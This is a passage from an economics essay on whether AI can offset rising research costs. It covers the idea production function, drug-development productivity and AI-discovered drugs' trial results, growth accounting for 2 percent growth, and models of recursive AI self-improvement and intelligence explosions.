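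At first, more automation encourages bolder research. But a successful firm keeps its monopoly only until the next discovery. Automation makes discoveries more frequent, partly because cheaper research draws in more firms. A bold discovery also gives rivals more to build on, so its owner loses the monopoly sooner. Beyond some level of automation, firms do better with modest discoveries that stay profitable for longer.

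In the baseline simulation, boldness peaks when AI does about 80 percent of the tasks. Knowledge growth keeps rising after that because the smaller discoveries come more often. Growth eventually falls only in an alternative simulation, where distant combinations add more knowledge and open more opportunities, and additional firms get in each other's way less. There, boldness peaks at about 25 percent automation and growth at about 70 percent.

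The retreat from bold research depends on two assumptions. The first is that bold discoveries open more opportunities for rivals than modest ones do. Otherwise, more automation always leads to bolder research. The second is that crowding is fairly mild. If each new firm hinders the others much, discoveries don't speed up enough to threaten the monopolies. Even if both assumptions hold, growth may keep rising, as it does in the baseline. The 70 percent figure is not a forecast, because the parameters are illustrative and do not come from data.

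The model also leaves out rising research costs. As in Romer's theory, a constant amount of research produces constant growth, so the slowdown comes entirely from firms' incentives, and longer patents might reduce it. Bazzichi and colleagues also discuss work by Joshua Gans that finds nearly the reverse order: limited AI favours incremental research, and only highly capable AI favours novel research. The prediction that automation will eventually hold back discovery could therefore easily change under different assumptions.

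### Physical limits and costlier equipment

Some fields need more elaborate equipment for each step forward. Chipmakers print circuits on silicon with light, and the wavelength limits how fine the lines can be, so finer circuits have required shorter wavelengths. The most advanced factories use extreme ultraviolet light, which air and glass absorb, so the machines have to work in a vacuum and focus the light with mirrors instead of lenses. Factories for each new generation of chips tend to cost more than those for the last. Bloom and colleagues counted research spending, so their beta of 0.2 for chips leaves out most of the cost of building factories.

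AI can help engineers design chips and the machines that make them, and can suggest which settings to try first, but it can't change the wavelength of light. Some faults show up only after a batch of silicon has been through the whole factory, which takes weeks or months. AI can shorten the planning and scheduling of a new plant, but builders still have to wait for concrete to set and for machines to arrive.

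### Better rivals and stricter rules

Between 1950 and 2010, the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research fell about a hundredfold, halving every nine years. Scannell and colleagues named this Eroom's law, reversing the "Moore" in Moore's law. They found a larger fall than Bloom and colleagues did, partly because they started 20 years earlier and adjusted spending for inflation instead of wages. Yearly approvals have roughly doubled since 2010, but according to the OECD essay, each new drug has fewer eligible patients, partly because more of the drugs treat rare diseases.

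One cause is that new drugs must compete with earlier successes. When a drug's patent expires, its price often falls to around a tenth of its old level, and the drug works as well as before. Generic drugs made up about a third of American prescriptions in 1994 and make up over 90 percent today. Scannell and Bosley call this the "better than the Beatles" problem, as if every new song had to improve on theirs. Good candidates may be no harder to find, but each adds less to what patients already have. AI can't remove this cause, and any good drugs it helps to discover will eventually become generics that later drugs must improve on.

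Safety and ethical standards have also raised the cost of developing drugs. In the 1950s and 1960s, doctors treated many patients as experimental material, which may have been very productive but would horrify people now. Modern trials are also more complex, and patients are harder to recruit. Deloitte's *Sixteen Years of Watching the Needle Move* estimates that large companies spent an average of $1.19 billion to bring a drug to market in 2010 and $2.67 billion in 2025. Development times fell during the pandemic, when regulators were flexible and companies agreed trial plans with them in advance, so some of the delay comes from procedures that governments could change with or without AI.

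The history of drug research is a reason not to judge AI by how much it lowers the cost of the early steps. Reading DNA and screening chemicals became far cheaper over the same six decades in which the number of new drugs per research dollar fell a hundredfold. According to the OECD essay, predicting which candidates will work in patients usually matters more than testing hundreds of times as many.

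### Which costs has AI lowered?

So far the savings have come mostly at the start of drug development. According to Santoro (2026), Insilico Medicine reports going from a chosen target to a candidate ready for safety tests in about 18 months for $2.6 million, work that traditionally took four to six years. AI accounts for only part of the saving. Insilico's founder said in City News Service's *AI-Driven Drug Research Hastens Discovery, But Can It Lead to Clinical Success?* (2026) that working in China takes about two years off a typical four and a half, and that adding AI brings the total down to as little as nine to 12 months.

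Drugs then go through three phases of human trials. Phase I mainly tests safety in a few people, Phase II gives the first real indication of whether the drug works, and Phase III tests it in a large group. Santoro cites a Boston Consulting Group count of about two dozen AI-discovered drugs. Between 80 and 90 percent passed Phase I, compared with about half historically, but only about 40 percent passed Phase II, which is the usual rate.

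If 40 percent of drugs pass Phase II, a company has to test ten to get four through. To get ten drugs into Phase II, it must start 20 in Phase I at the historical success rate, or about 12 at an 85 percent success rate. At Santoro's average of $4 million per Phase I trial, running eight fewer trials saves about $32 million. The ten Phase II trials still cost $130 million, and Phase III costs more per trial.

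Newer figures are mixed. *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) reports a 75 percent success rate in Phase I for AI-enabled drugs at small companies, but a Phase II rate no better than at similar companies without AI. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* gives a Phase II rate of 45 percent for companies built around AI and 29 percent for the industry. If AI caused that difference, each success would take about a third fewer Phase II trials, a far more valuable saving than any in Phase I. But both samples are small, and Roland's comparison is fairer because it uses similar companies. As of October 2026, no AI-discovered drug had full approval in the United States, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*.

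The pattern may be similar in materials science. *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind's GNoME system predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures, of which outside researchers had made 736. Nobody has tried to make most of the predicted structures, so these figures don't give a success rate, but they show how far laboratory work can fall behind when predictions are easy to generate.

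Trials have not become faster overall. Roland reports that drug development took longer in 2025 and that slow patient enrolment was an important reason. AI can help find patients and prepare paperwork, but Shaywitz points out that computing cannot make a disease progress faster, so doctors still have to wait to see whether a drug worked. A blood test or scan that reliably predicted the outcome would shorten the wait, but to show that it is reliable, researchers first have to follow patients until the outcome is known.

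## How much AI progress would it take to keep growth at 2 percent?

AI could raise future incomes a good deal without pushing growth above its old rate, because growth may slow without it. Steady growth needs ever more research effort, and the number of researchers is growing more slowly than it used to. If the number of human researchers stopped growing, AI would have to add about 4 percent to research effort every year to keep growth at 2 percent, on the usual estimate of beta.

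### One trend, many inventions

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones calls this possibility "business as usual". In the 1870s, when the American growth record begins, Thomas Edison was just starting his experiments with electric lighting. Fifty years later, electricity had transformed factories and cities. Combustion engines, antibiotics, transistors, personal computers and the internet followed. Jones, quoted on the blog Conversable Economist, observes that many of these inventions also automated parts of research, for example through better scientific instruments, yet apparently none changed the long-run growth rate.

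General purpose technologies may matter less than people think. Jones (2023), in *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth*, suggests instead that a new one every few decades may have kept growth from falling. Each technology would have raised the level of income but boosted growth only temporarily, and the next would have arrived in time to replace that boost.

The size of past booms makes this plausible. In *Understanding AI and Productivity*, an essay for the Economic Innovation Group, Syverson (2026) estimates that earlier general purpose technologies added 1 to 1.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth for a decade or two. That adds up to a 10 to 35 percent increase in income. If one such technology arrives every 40 years, the average contribution is 0.25 to 0.75 points a year, so without them growth would have been well below 2 percent. The computer boom also faded, as the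 argument requires. American output per hour grew by nearly 3 percent a year between 1995 and 2004 and by about 1.5 percent a year in the 2010s.

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) gives a much larger figure for automation as a whole. Jones and Tonetti divide production into tasks, each done by people or by machines, and find that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Most of the gain from automation comes from moving tasks from people to the faster-improving machines. If American businesses had automated nothing further after 1950, while machines and people kept improving at their actual rates, 87 percent of TFP growth up to 2023 would not have happened. This figure is uncertain because Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks had been automated each year, a measurement they themselves call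 "heroic".

The argument also assumes some luck, since very different technologies had to arrive at about the right times, with about the right effects, to keep growth nearly constant for 150 years. The historical record is consistent with the argument but can't confirm it, because nobody can observe what growth would have been without electricity.

AI may be a technology of the same kind. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, point out that most inventions raise growth only while they spread. General purpose technologies raise it for longer because they keep improving and prompt further inventions. So do what the paper calls inventions in the method of invention, such as the microscope, because they make research cheaper. The paper gives suggestive evidence that generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and code, is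 both. With beta above zero, however, a single fall in the cost of research has only a level effect. To support growth for decades, AI would have to keep making research cheaper.

### Where the 2 percent came from

The case that growth would slow without a new technology comes from Jones's growth accounting. He starts with income growth of 2 percent a year since 1950 and subtracts the contribution of each source. Capital per unit of output hardly changed, so it contributed nothing. Average schooling rose by a little under one year per decade, and each year of schooling raises a worker's output by roughly 5 to 7 percent. The share of people in work rose from around 55 to 62 percent. Subtracting the contributions of schooling and employment leaves 1.3 percentage points for total factor productivity (TFP).

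Jones attributes part of this to better use of talent. In 1960, white men made up 94 percent of American doctors, lawyers and managers, and by 2010 their share was 60 percent. The growth of ideas accounts for the remaining 1.0 percentage point. To split that growth into its sources, Jones assumes that 1 percent more research effort eventually yields a third of a percent more technology. A workforce growing by 1 percent a year then explains a third of the growth of ideas, and the growing share of people in research explains the rest. In *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth*, Fernald and Jones (2014) estimated this number from data. In their data, research effort grew by 4.2 percent a year and ideas by 1.61 percent, which gives 0.38 instead of a third.

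| Source | Points of growth a year | Why it cannot continue indefinitely |
|---|---|---|
| Rising education | 0.5 | People can spend only part of their lives in school |
| Growing share of people in research | 0.7 | The share cannot exceed 100 percent and will level off far sooner |
| Better use of talent | 0.3 | The gains end once everyone has the job that suits them best |
| Growing share of people in work | 0.2 | The share cannot exceed 100 percent |
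| Population growth | 0.3 | It has no fixed limit, but birth rates are falling |

Education is closest to its limit. Americans born in the 1880s spent about seven years in school and those born in the 1970s spent almost 14, but later generations have not stayed longer. Research has far more room to grow. The United States now invests over 6 percent of its output in research, software and entertainment, up from about 1 percent in the 1930s, but fewer than 10 million of the world's more than 7 billion people are researchers.

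Research employment is already growing more slowly. In the United States it grew by 3.4 percent a year between 1981 and 2003 and by 2.1 percent between 2003 and 2018. Across OECD countries the rate fell from 4.1 to 2.8 percent. Adding China and Russia removes most of the slowdown, but it is hard to say how much Chinese research has advanced the world's technology and how much has gone into catching up.

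TFP growth has slowed too. In American private business it averaged 1.1 percent a year from 1990 to 2003 and 0.6 percent afterwards. The slowdown was worse in manufacturing, where growth fell from 1.6 to 0.4 percent. Because manufacturing output is easier to measure, this is evidence against the common explanation that official statistics miss the value of free online services.

If every source except population growth ran out, income would grow by 0.3 percent a year. It would then take about 230 years to double instead of 35.

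### When the number of researchers falls

Even 0.3 percent growth depends on a growing population. Women in high-income countries have 1.7 children on average, and keeping a population constant takes slightly more than two. *The End of Economic Growth?* (Jones 2022) shows that if the population shrinks, living standards eventually stop rising.

Say that the number of researchers falls by a constant percentage eta each year, and that technology is growing at rate g when the decline begins. Solving the idea production function gives the highest level that technology can ever reach:

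final level / current level = (1 + beta × g / (lambda × eta))^(1 / beta)

With beta at 3.1, lambda at 1, g at 1.3 percent and research input falling 0.5 percent a year, technology eventually levels off at about twice its current level. After a century it would be 1.6 times today's level, compared with 3.7 times if it grew at a steady 1.3 percent a year.

A low beta delays the end of growth but doesn't prevent it. Even in Romer's version of the equation, where beta is zero, technology would level off at about 13 times what it is today, because a shrinking population can only ever do a finite amount of research.

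Research could also draw on more people. China and India each have as many people as the United States, western Europe and Japan together. Jones calculates that if economic development multiplied the world's researchers by three to seven, and half of the effect came within a century, growth would be 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points a year higher. Women made up only about 12 percent of American inventors in 2020, and removing the barriers they face could add up to 0.3 points a year over the next century, according to an estimate by Jean-Felix Brouillette that Jones cites. Together these gains would be about as large as the contribution from the growing share of people in research. They are also level effects, which raise growth only temporarily, but they would be spread over a century or more, so AI is less indispensable than the accounting alone implies.

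### How much AI would replace the missing researchers?

If human research effort stopped growing today, AI would have to supply all further growth in research effort. To keep TFP growing by 1.3 percent a year with beta at 3.1 and lambda at 1, total research effort would have to grow by 3.1 times 1.3, or about 4 percent a year.

Suppose also that AI does 5 percent of research tasks, measured by their share of research costs, and that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human work is 1. Research effort is then

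R = H^0.95 × C^0.05

where H is human research effort and C is the amount of work done by AI. If C grows 2.5-fold a year and H stays the same, R grows by a factor of 2.5^0.05, or about 4.7 percent a year. That is slightly more than enough. It would be almost exactly enough if human research effort were shrinking by 0.5 percent a year.

Growth of 2.5-fold a year is fast but plausible. Baily and colleagues cite an estimate that the cost of training an AI model of a given size halved about every eight months through 2024, which is a 2.8-fold yearly gain for the same money.

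This speed is why a small share of the work is enough. Ordinary laboratory equipment would not be enough, because in the long run the stock of equipment grows only about as fast as the economy. For that case, Jones derives a growth rate of n / (beta − alpha), where n is population growth and alpha is the share of research tasks that machines do. With population growth of 1 percent and beta at 3.1, technology grows by 0.32 percent a year if machines do none of the research and by 0.38 percent if they do half of it. This may be why a century of better instruments had so little effect on the growth rate.

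The share of research that AI would have to do rises quickly if its expansion slows. The last column uses the lower beta that results if researchers in the 1930s did three times as much work as the records show.

| Yearly growth in AI research work | AI's share needed, beta 3.1 | AI's share needed, beta 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 4.4% | 3.1% |
| Twofold | 5.8% | 4.1% |
| 50% | 9.9% | 7.1% |
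| 30% | 15% | 11% |
| 10% | 42% | 30% |

Some slowing is inevitable, since anything that grows 2.5-fold a year grows 9,500-fold in a decade. AI would also have to contribute more if schooling and employment stopped adding to growth. TFP would then have to grow by the full 2 percent a year, so research effort would have to grow 6.2 percent a year. At the fastest expansion in the table, that would require an AI share of about 7 percent.

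### What would break the result

The weakest assumption is the elasticity of 1. If it is 0.5, with AI still starting at 5 percent of research costs, expanding AI work 2.5-fold each year raises research effort by 3.1 percent in the first year, 1.3 percent in the second and 0.5 percent in the third. The total gain never exceeds 5.3 percent, however much AI work there is, because the human tasks become the constraint.

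AI could still keep research effort growing by taking over more tasks, which frees people to concentrate on those that remain. With an elasticity of 0.5, and AI so cheap that its own tasks never limit research, it would have to take over about 2 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. After 35 years, people would be doing half as many kinds of task. That is much more demanding than doing a fixed 5 percent of the work, though it doesn't seem impossible. In Jones and Tonetti's simulation of an economy where automation spreads this way, growth speeds up, but slowly.

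The history of computers is a partial test of the illustration. Jones notes that a desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s. Information technology has earned roughly 3 to 4.5 percent of American business income since the mid-1980s. With an elasticity of 1 and a share of that size, the increase in transistors would have added about 1.4 percentage points a year to growth. In Jones's accounting, TFP growth from all sources is only about that large, which would leave nothing for any other invention. Either computers are poor substitutes for the work around them, or doubling the number of transistors much less than doubles the useful work done. The same could be true of AI, in which case the shares in the table are too low.

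If the drag on growth lies outside research, as Fort and colleagues found, an extra 4 percent of research effort a year might also be too little.

### Growth before the 19th century

One objection is that there is nothing special about 2 percent growth. At that rate, income rises about 400 million-fold in 1,000 years, so growth must have been far slower for most of history. *Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"*, a forum post, argues that acceleration is the long-run pattern and that the recent slowdown is the exception. Over the long run, people got better at finding ideas and more of them searched, which outweighed the rising difficulty. If difficulty were all that mattered, hunter-gatherers would have made the fastest progress, because every easy discovery was still available.

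This is a good reason not to treat 2 percent as a law, but a weaker reason to expect acceleration to resume, because the same theory can explain both the earlier acceleration and the steady growth that followed. For much of history, better technology fed more people, and more people had more ideas, so growth could speed up. That feedback loop broke when richer families began having fewer children. AI might restore it, since an economy can spend its extra income on more computers instead of raising more people. Whether this would overcome rising research costs depends on conditions that we can't determine from the historical pattern.

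The stronger objection is that no earlier tool replaced the researcher. Computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, but as Jones points out, people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. An AI that could also make those decisions could do the whole job. Research effort would then grow as fast as AI. With beta at 3.1, if that effort grew 2.5-fold each year, technology could grow about 30 percent a year for as long as the expansion lasted.

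Research has been partly automated many times in the past 150 years but never fully automated, so the record is reasonable evidence about an AI that does 5 percent of research tasks but poor evidence about one that does all of them. Jones himself considers it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will make growth accelerate.

### Forecasts for the next decade

Forecasts of AI's effect on TFP growth over the next ten years differ by a factor of at least seven. Jones and Tonetti cite two studies from 2024. Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise it by less than 0.1 percentage points a year. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel disputed some of the numbers he used and estimated 0.7 points.

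These figures are on a different scale from the growth accounting. When technology improves, businesses also invest in more machines, so income eventually rises by more than TFP as statisticians usually measure it. If workers receive two-thirds of income, it rises about 1.5 times as much. Jones's 1.3 percent already includes the effect of this extra investment, so it corresponds to a little under 0.9 percent in the usual measure of TFP.

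If education and the growing research share stopped contributing, income growth would fall by 1.2 points. Offsetting that would take about 0.8 points of TFP growth on the usual scale. Aghion and Bunel's estimate of AI's effect would supply nearly all of this, and Acemoglu's at most an eighth. Research employment is still growing, so income growth has not yet fallen by the full 1.2 points, and an AI effect of 0.7 points in the next decade could raise growth somewhat above its trend.

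Both estimates mainly count the savings from using AI in existing work. They largely leave out AI that speeds up discovery, the subject of the 5 percent illustration, so they would be too low if that effect became large. They may also be out of date. Mint's *The AI productivity boom is not here (yet)* (2026) reports that the latest models can complete complex, time-consuming tasks with little supervision.

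Limited adoption is a reason for caution in the other direction. Baily and colleagues cite a representative Census Bureau survey in which about 17 percent of American firms used AI in March 2026. Half of workers had used it at work by the end of 2025, but only 13 percent used it daily.

### Productivity figures up to late 2026

American productivity growth has picked up. Output per hour grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity* page. A single quarter means little, and The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports a rise of 2.1 percent over the preceding year. Growth has averaged 2.2 percent a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5 percent between 2007 and 2019.

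That is a return to the trend in output per hour, which has grown by about 2.1 percent a year since 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). TFP growth has also recovered, from 0.6 percent a year in the previous business cycle to 1.0 percent from 2019 to 2025, according to the Bureau's *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026). On Jones's scale, it rose from about 0.9 to about 1.5 percent, slightly above the 1.3 percent in his accounting.

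The timing of the recovery suggests that AI didn't cause it, so it doesn't support the business-as-usual argument. Syverson dates the faster growth from the middle of 2022, before ChatGPT was released and when AI investment was still small. The timing better matches a change during the pandemic, when Americans began changing jobs and starting businesses more often. TFP growth then fell from 1.5 percent in 2024 to 0.8 percent in 2025, while the use of AI was spreading. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI has had little effect on aggregate productivity so far and that the recovery probably has older causes.

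Some of the pickup may not reflect better technology. According to Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco research cited by Mint, underlying productivity gains are close to zero, excluding output driven by the investment boom. Tighter immigration policy also raised average output per worker by removing people from lower-productivity industries such as farming and construction.

If AI were already raising productivity, the gains should appear first in the industries that use it most. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that productivity in the information sector has grown much faster than usual since generative AI appeared, and much faster than in the overall economy. But this sector includes software companies, and Carollo and colleagues note that the makers of AI models now account for a noticeable part of the software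 industry's output. Some of the gain may therefore come from selling AI rather than using it.

Syverson compared industries more broadly and found that those that had adopted more AI by 2025 contributed more to the rise in productivity growth, but the relationship was weak enough to be due to chance. It is more than twice as strong without retail, where productivity rose sharply despite little use of AI. Syverson admits that dropping an industry that doesn't fit the pattern makes the comparison statistically shaky.

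Official figures may also understate AI's early benefits. Businesses have to retrain staff and reorganise their work before they benefit from a new technology, and national accounts record the cost of this work but rarely count the result as investment. Measured productivity is therefore too low while companies are making these changes and too high later, when they benefit from them. Syverson and two co-authors found that for earlier technologies the period of understatement could last well over a decade. A modest figure for 2026 therefore doesn't rule out a larger effect later, and a boom in the 2030s could partly be the delayed result of work companies are doing now.

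## When does self-improvement outrun rising research costs?

The illustrations so far took the growth rate of AI's research work as given. If AI also does the research that improves AI, its own progress helps set that rate. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician Irving John Good (1966) imagined a machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, the machine could design a better one, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

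### The missing premise

Good's conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10 percent better than itself, the successor manages a 5 percent improvement, the next machine 2.5 percent, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, as Good supposed, yet none is more than about 21 percent better than the first. His argument also needs the premise that machines get better at finding improvements at least as fast as improvements get harder to find. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues make the same objection in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). If returns diminish fast enough, AI could take over all of AI research without setting off an explosion.

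Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, gave an early statement of the question in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He called the key issue "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much extra thinking power a system gains by spending its thinking on improving itself. He quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who held that the argument for an intelligence explosion depends on a "proportionality thesis", which says that a given increase in intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. The example above does not meet this condition, because each gain yields one only half as large.

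Yudkowsky sketched arguments for both low and high returns. Many computing problems need exponentially more computing for each equal step in performance, and if improving AI is similar, self-improvement would fizzle out. But evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it took to get from earlier apes to *Homo erectus*, which suggests high returns. Neither argument comes close to a measurement, and Yudkowsky calls the evolutionary one "incredibly oversimplified". He mainly proposed that researchers write down the return curves they had in mind, so that the curves could be tested against evidence. The idea production function is one way to do that.

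### When AI does all the research

Suppose AI does every research task. Research effort then depends on the amount of computing, C, and on how much research each unit of computing can do. The simplest assumption is that research per unit of computing rises in proportion to the level of technology, A:

R = A × C

Doubling the technology would then have the same effect on research effort as doubling the number of chips. Putting this into the equation for growth gives

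growth rate of A = delta × (A × C)^lambda / A^beta = delta × C^lambda × A^(lambda − beta)

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) both derive this relationship. If computing is fixed, only the last factor changes. Better technology adds to research effort, which raises growth through lambda, but it also uses up easy discoveries, which lowers growth through beta. Growth fades if the returns to research, r = lambda / beta, are below 1, stays constant only if r is exactly 1, and accelerates if r is above 1.

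The threshold for r is 1 because each doubling of cumulative research takes twice as much research as the last. Suppose lambda is 1. If r is 1.25, doubling cumulative research raises technology about 2.4-fold, so the same chips do 2.4 times as much research a year and the next doubling comes sooner. If r is 0.8, technology rises only 1.7-fold and the next doubling takes longer.

The table starts from growth of 2 percent a year, with lambda at 1 and computing fixed.

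| Doublings of technology so far | Growth if beta is 1.25 (r = 0.8) | Growth if beta is 1 (r = 1) | Growth if beta is 0.8 (r = 1.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 5 | 0.84% | 2% | 4% |
| 10 | 0.35% | 2% | 8% |
| 20 | 0.06% | 2% | 32% |
| Years taken by the first ten doublings | 931 | 347 | 188 |

When r is above 1, technology in the model becomes infinite after 1 / ((lambda − beta) × the starting growth rate) years. With lambda at 1, beta at 0.8 and starting growth of 2 percent, that is 1 / (0.2 × 0.02), or 250 years. The first ten doublings take 188 years, the next ten take 47, and all the remaining doublings happen in the last 16. Nobody expects infinite technology, so the model must stop applying before then.

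An "explosive" path may therefore take a long time to produce fast growth. Cunningham and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as AI capabilities going to infinity in finite time, whereas Chan and colleagues use the term for years of progress compressed into months or less. An economy on the 250-year path would meet the first definition from the start, yet after a century it would be growing by only 3.3 percent a year.

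How soon the model reaches infinity depends heavily on how fast self-improvement starts. Chan and colleagues use an estimate that better software alone halves the computing needed to train a given AI about every four and a half months. If self-improvement began at that pace, with beta still at 0.8, the model would reach infinity in under three years. The values of lambda and beta for AI research are an empirical question that the economy-wide estimates don't settle.

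### How much research does better technology buy?

This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that R equals A × C. According to Chan and colleagues, the assumption holds if progress means running the same AI on less computing power, because the same chips can then run proportionally more AI researchers. If progress instead means more capable AI, we'd have to know how many of the earlier AI researchers one more capable AI researcher is worth.

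*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) allows for a looser connection between technology and research productivity. If a 1 percent improvement in technology raises research per unit of computing by eta percent, growth accelerates only if lambda × eta exceeds beta. With lambda at 1 and beta at 0.8, growth accelerates if eta is 1 but slowly fades if eta is 0.75.

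Eta could also be above 1. Tadepalli points out that standard growth models treat enough first-year computer science students as equal to one outstanding AI researcher, which is hard to believe. If a brilliant researcher can do things that no number of mediocre ones can, then just counting researchers underestimates what more capable AI adds to research.

Eta is probably well below 1 for the economy as a whole. Better seeds and safer surgery raise total factor productivity, but they hardly help a data centre do more research. The model fits AI software much better than it fits technology in general, so finding that r is above 1 for AI software would not by itself show that the whole economy is about to accelerate.

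### Could self-improvement hold growth at 2 percent?

If computing is fixed, growth is steady only if r equals 1. The growth rate is then delta × C^lambda, which resembles Romer's equation with computing in place of researchers and matches it exactly if lambda is 1. So even if r were 1, growth would be 2 percent only if the world happened to have the right amount of computing.

If beta is close to lambda but not equal to it, growth drifts away from 2 percent only slowly. With growth starting at 2 percent and lambda at 1, any beta between about 0.97 and 1.04 keeps growth between 1.8 and 2.2 percent for the next 150 years. That range is narrow compared with the spread of beta estimates, which run from 0.2 for chips to about 7 for corn. At the economy-wide estimate of 3.1, growth would halve within 24 years. Self-improvement alone could therefore sustain the historical growth rate only by coincidence.

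### Steady growth from growing computing

The coincidence is unnecessary if computing keeps growing. When r is below 1, each advance in technology lowers the growth rate and each addition to computing raises it. Growth settles where the two effects cancel:

growth rate of A = lambda × g / (beta − lambda)

where g is the growth rate of computing. With beta at 3.1 and lambda at 1, computing growth of 4.2 percent a year gives technology growth of 2 percent. Research effort has to grow by 6.2 percent a year for that, as before, but AI's own improvement now supplies 2 points of it. This is semi-endogenous growth with computing in the role that population used to play.

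The feedback also increases the gain from a one-off expansion. With beta at 3.1 and AI doing the research, a tenfold increase in computing eventually raises technology threefold, while the same increase in human research effort raises it a little over twofold. The gain is larger with AI because better technology lets every chip do more research, but it still raises only the level of technology, not its long-run growth rate.

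Self-improvement could thus help sustain 2 percent growth for a long time even if r is far below 1. The formula also allows much faster growth. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the supply of AI chips is growing about 3.3-fold a year. If that continued and AI did all research, the formula would give technology growth of about 77 percent a year, even with r at only 0.32. Such a build-out couldn't last long, since it would soon cost more than the world produces, and technology growth would fall back as chip growth slowed.

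Growth of 4.2 percent a year is a far lower requirement, but it is still faster than the economy grows. If income rises 2 percent a year and people spend a constant share of it on computing, the price of computing has to fall by about 2 percent a year. Computing has become cheaper much faster than that, but only because chipmakers kept spending more on research. Better AI might help chipmakers, and it might raise the income that pays for the chips. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model both of these further loops, either of which makes acceleration easier to reach.

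Burtsev (2026) emphasises in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* that extra computing doesn't change whether self-improvement speeds up or fades. On the 250-year path, quadrupling the computing at the start would cut the wait to about 63 years. With beta at 1.25, the same increase would lift growth to 8 percent, but growth would then fade. Rapid progress is therefore poor evidence that r is above 1, because a big enough purchase of chips produces rapid progress at any r.

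### Why acceleration may stop

Lambda and beta may change as technology advances. Chan and colleagues note that r must eventually fall below 1, because AI will run into physical and computational limits. Any acceleration would then be temporary, and its size would depend on how far away those limits are.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) model a ceiling on software efficiency by subtracting a fixed amount from r each time efficiency doubles, so that r reaches zero at the ceiling. Suppose the ceiling is 10 billion times the starting level, lambda is 1 and r starts at 1.25. When software is 100 times better than at the start, r has fallen to 1 and progress stops accelerating, at only about 1.6 times its original pace. Progress then slows, returning to its original pace by the time software is about 5,000 times better than at the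 start.

If r starts higher, at 2, acceleration continues much further, until software is 100,000 times better. Davidson and Houlden put the ceiling somewhere between a million and 10 million billion times the level of the first AI able to automate AI research, which they admit involves a fair amount of guesswork. The straight-line fall in r is also an assumption. If r stayed high until software was just below the ceiling, the spurt would be much bigger.

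Burtsev reaches a similar result with a different model. The ratio of the strength of the feedback to the rate at which research becomes harder has the same threshold of 1. As a given approach to AI nears its limits, the difficulty rises without bound and the ratio falls towards zero. But a new kind of AI system could raise those limits and start another acceleration, so the end of one wouldn't rule out more.

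A spurt can also end well before AI as a whole reaches any limit. Cunningham and colleagues consider an AI system that relies on two algorithms, only one of which AI is good at improving. Suppose each uses half of the computing. Making one of them 100 times more efficient cuts the total by just under half, and further improvements to that algorithm can save little more. Progress then stalls until AI learns to improve the other one. Cunningham and colleagues expect the fastest gains where checking an improvement takes few resources, as in the code that runs a finished model, and slower gains in designing new kinds of model.

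Some components can improve only so much. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its efficiency. Early results from automated AI research could therefore look explosive simply because researchers had used AI on the components that were easiest to improve.

All of this limits what a measurement of r can establish. Tadepalli defines self-sustaining acceleration by how growth behaves as technology advances without limit, to exclude temporary rises. No experiment can observe growth in that limit. Ord similarly argues that returns measured over a finite stretch can neither confirm nor rule out growth to infinity, because what happens later could reverse the result. An r of 1.25 today is good evidence that progress will speed up for a while, but much weaker evidence about how long the speed-up will last.

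### The time each round takes

In the equations so far, a better AI starts contributing to research as soon as somebody discovers the improvement. In practice, developers first have to write code, run experiments and often train a new model. Training a leading model can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues.

Yudkowsky uses the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, to show how much such delays matter. Each neutron produced an average of 1.0006 new ones. The reaction took two minutes to double because a small share of the new neutrons emerged after a delay. If the same multiplication had come from immediate neutrons alone, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

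Acceleration can continue despite the delay from retraining, because developers can use some of their efficiency gains to shorten it. In the central case of Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), software efficiency has to double five times for the pace of progress to double, as in the example with beta at 0.8. Retraining raises the number to six, because developers use one doubling to train an equally capable model in half the time and need the other five to speed up the research. Acceleration is then about 20 percent slower.

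Retraining delays progress more if AI takes over research suddenly, before training times have come down. In one of Forethought's simulations, software reaches infinity in about five months without retraining and about 16 months with it, if the first training run takes 100 days. If the first run takes 30 days, the 16 months falls to 10. These rough figures come from a simple spreadsheet and assume that training time can keep shrinking towards zero.

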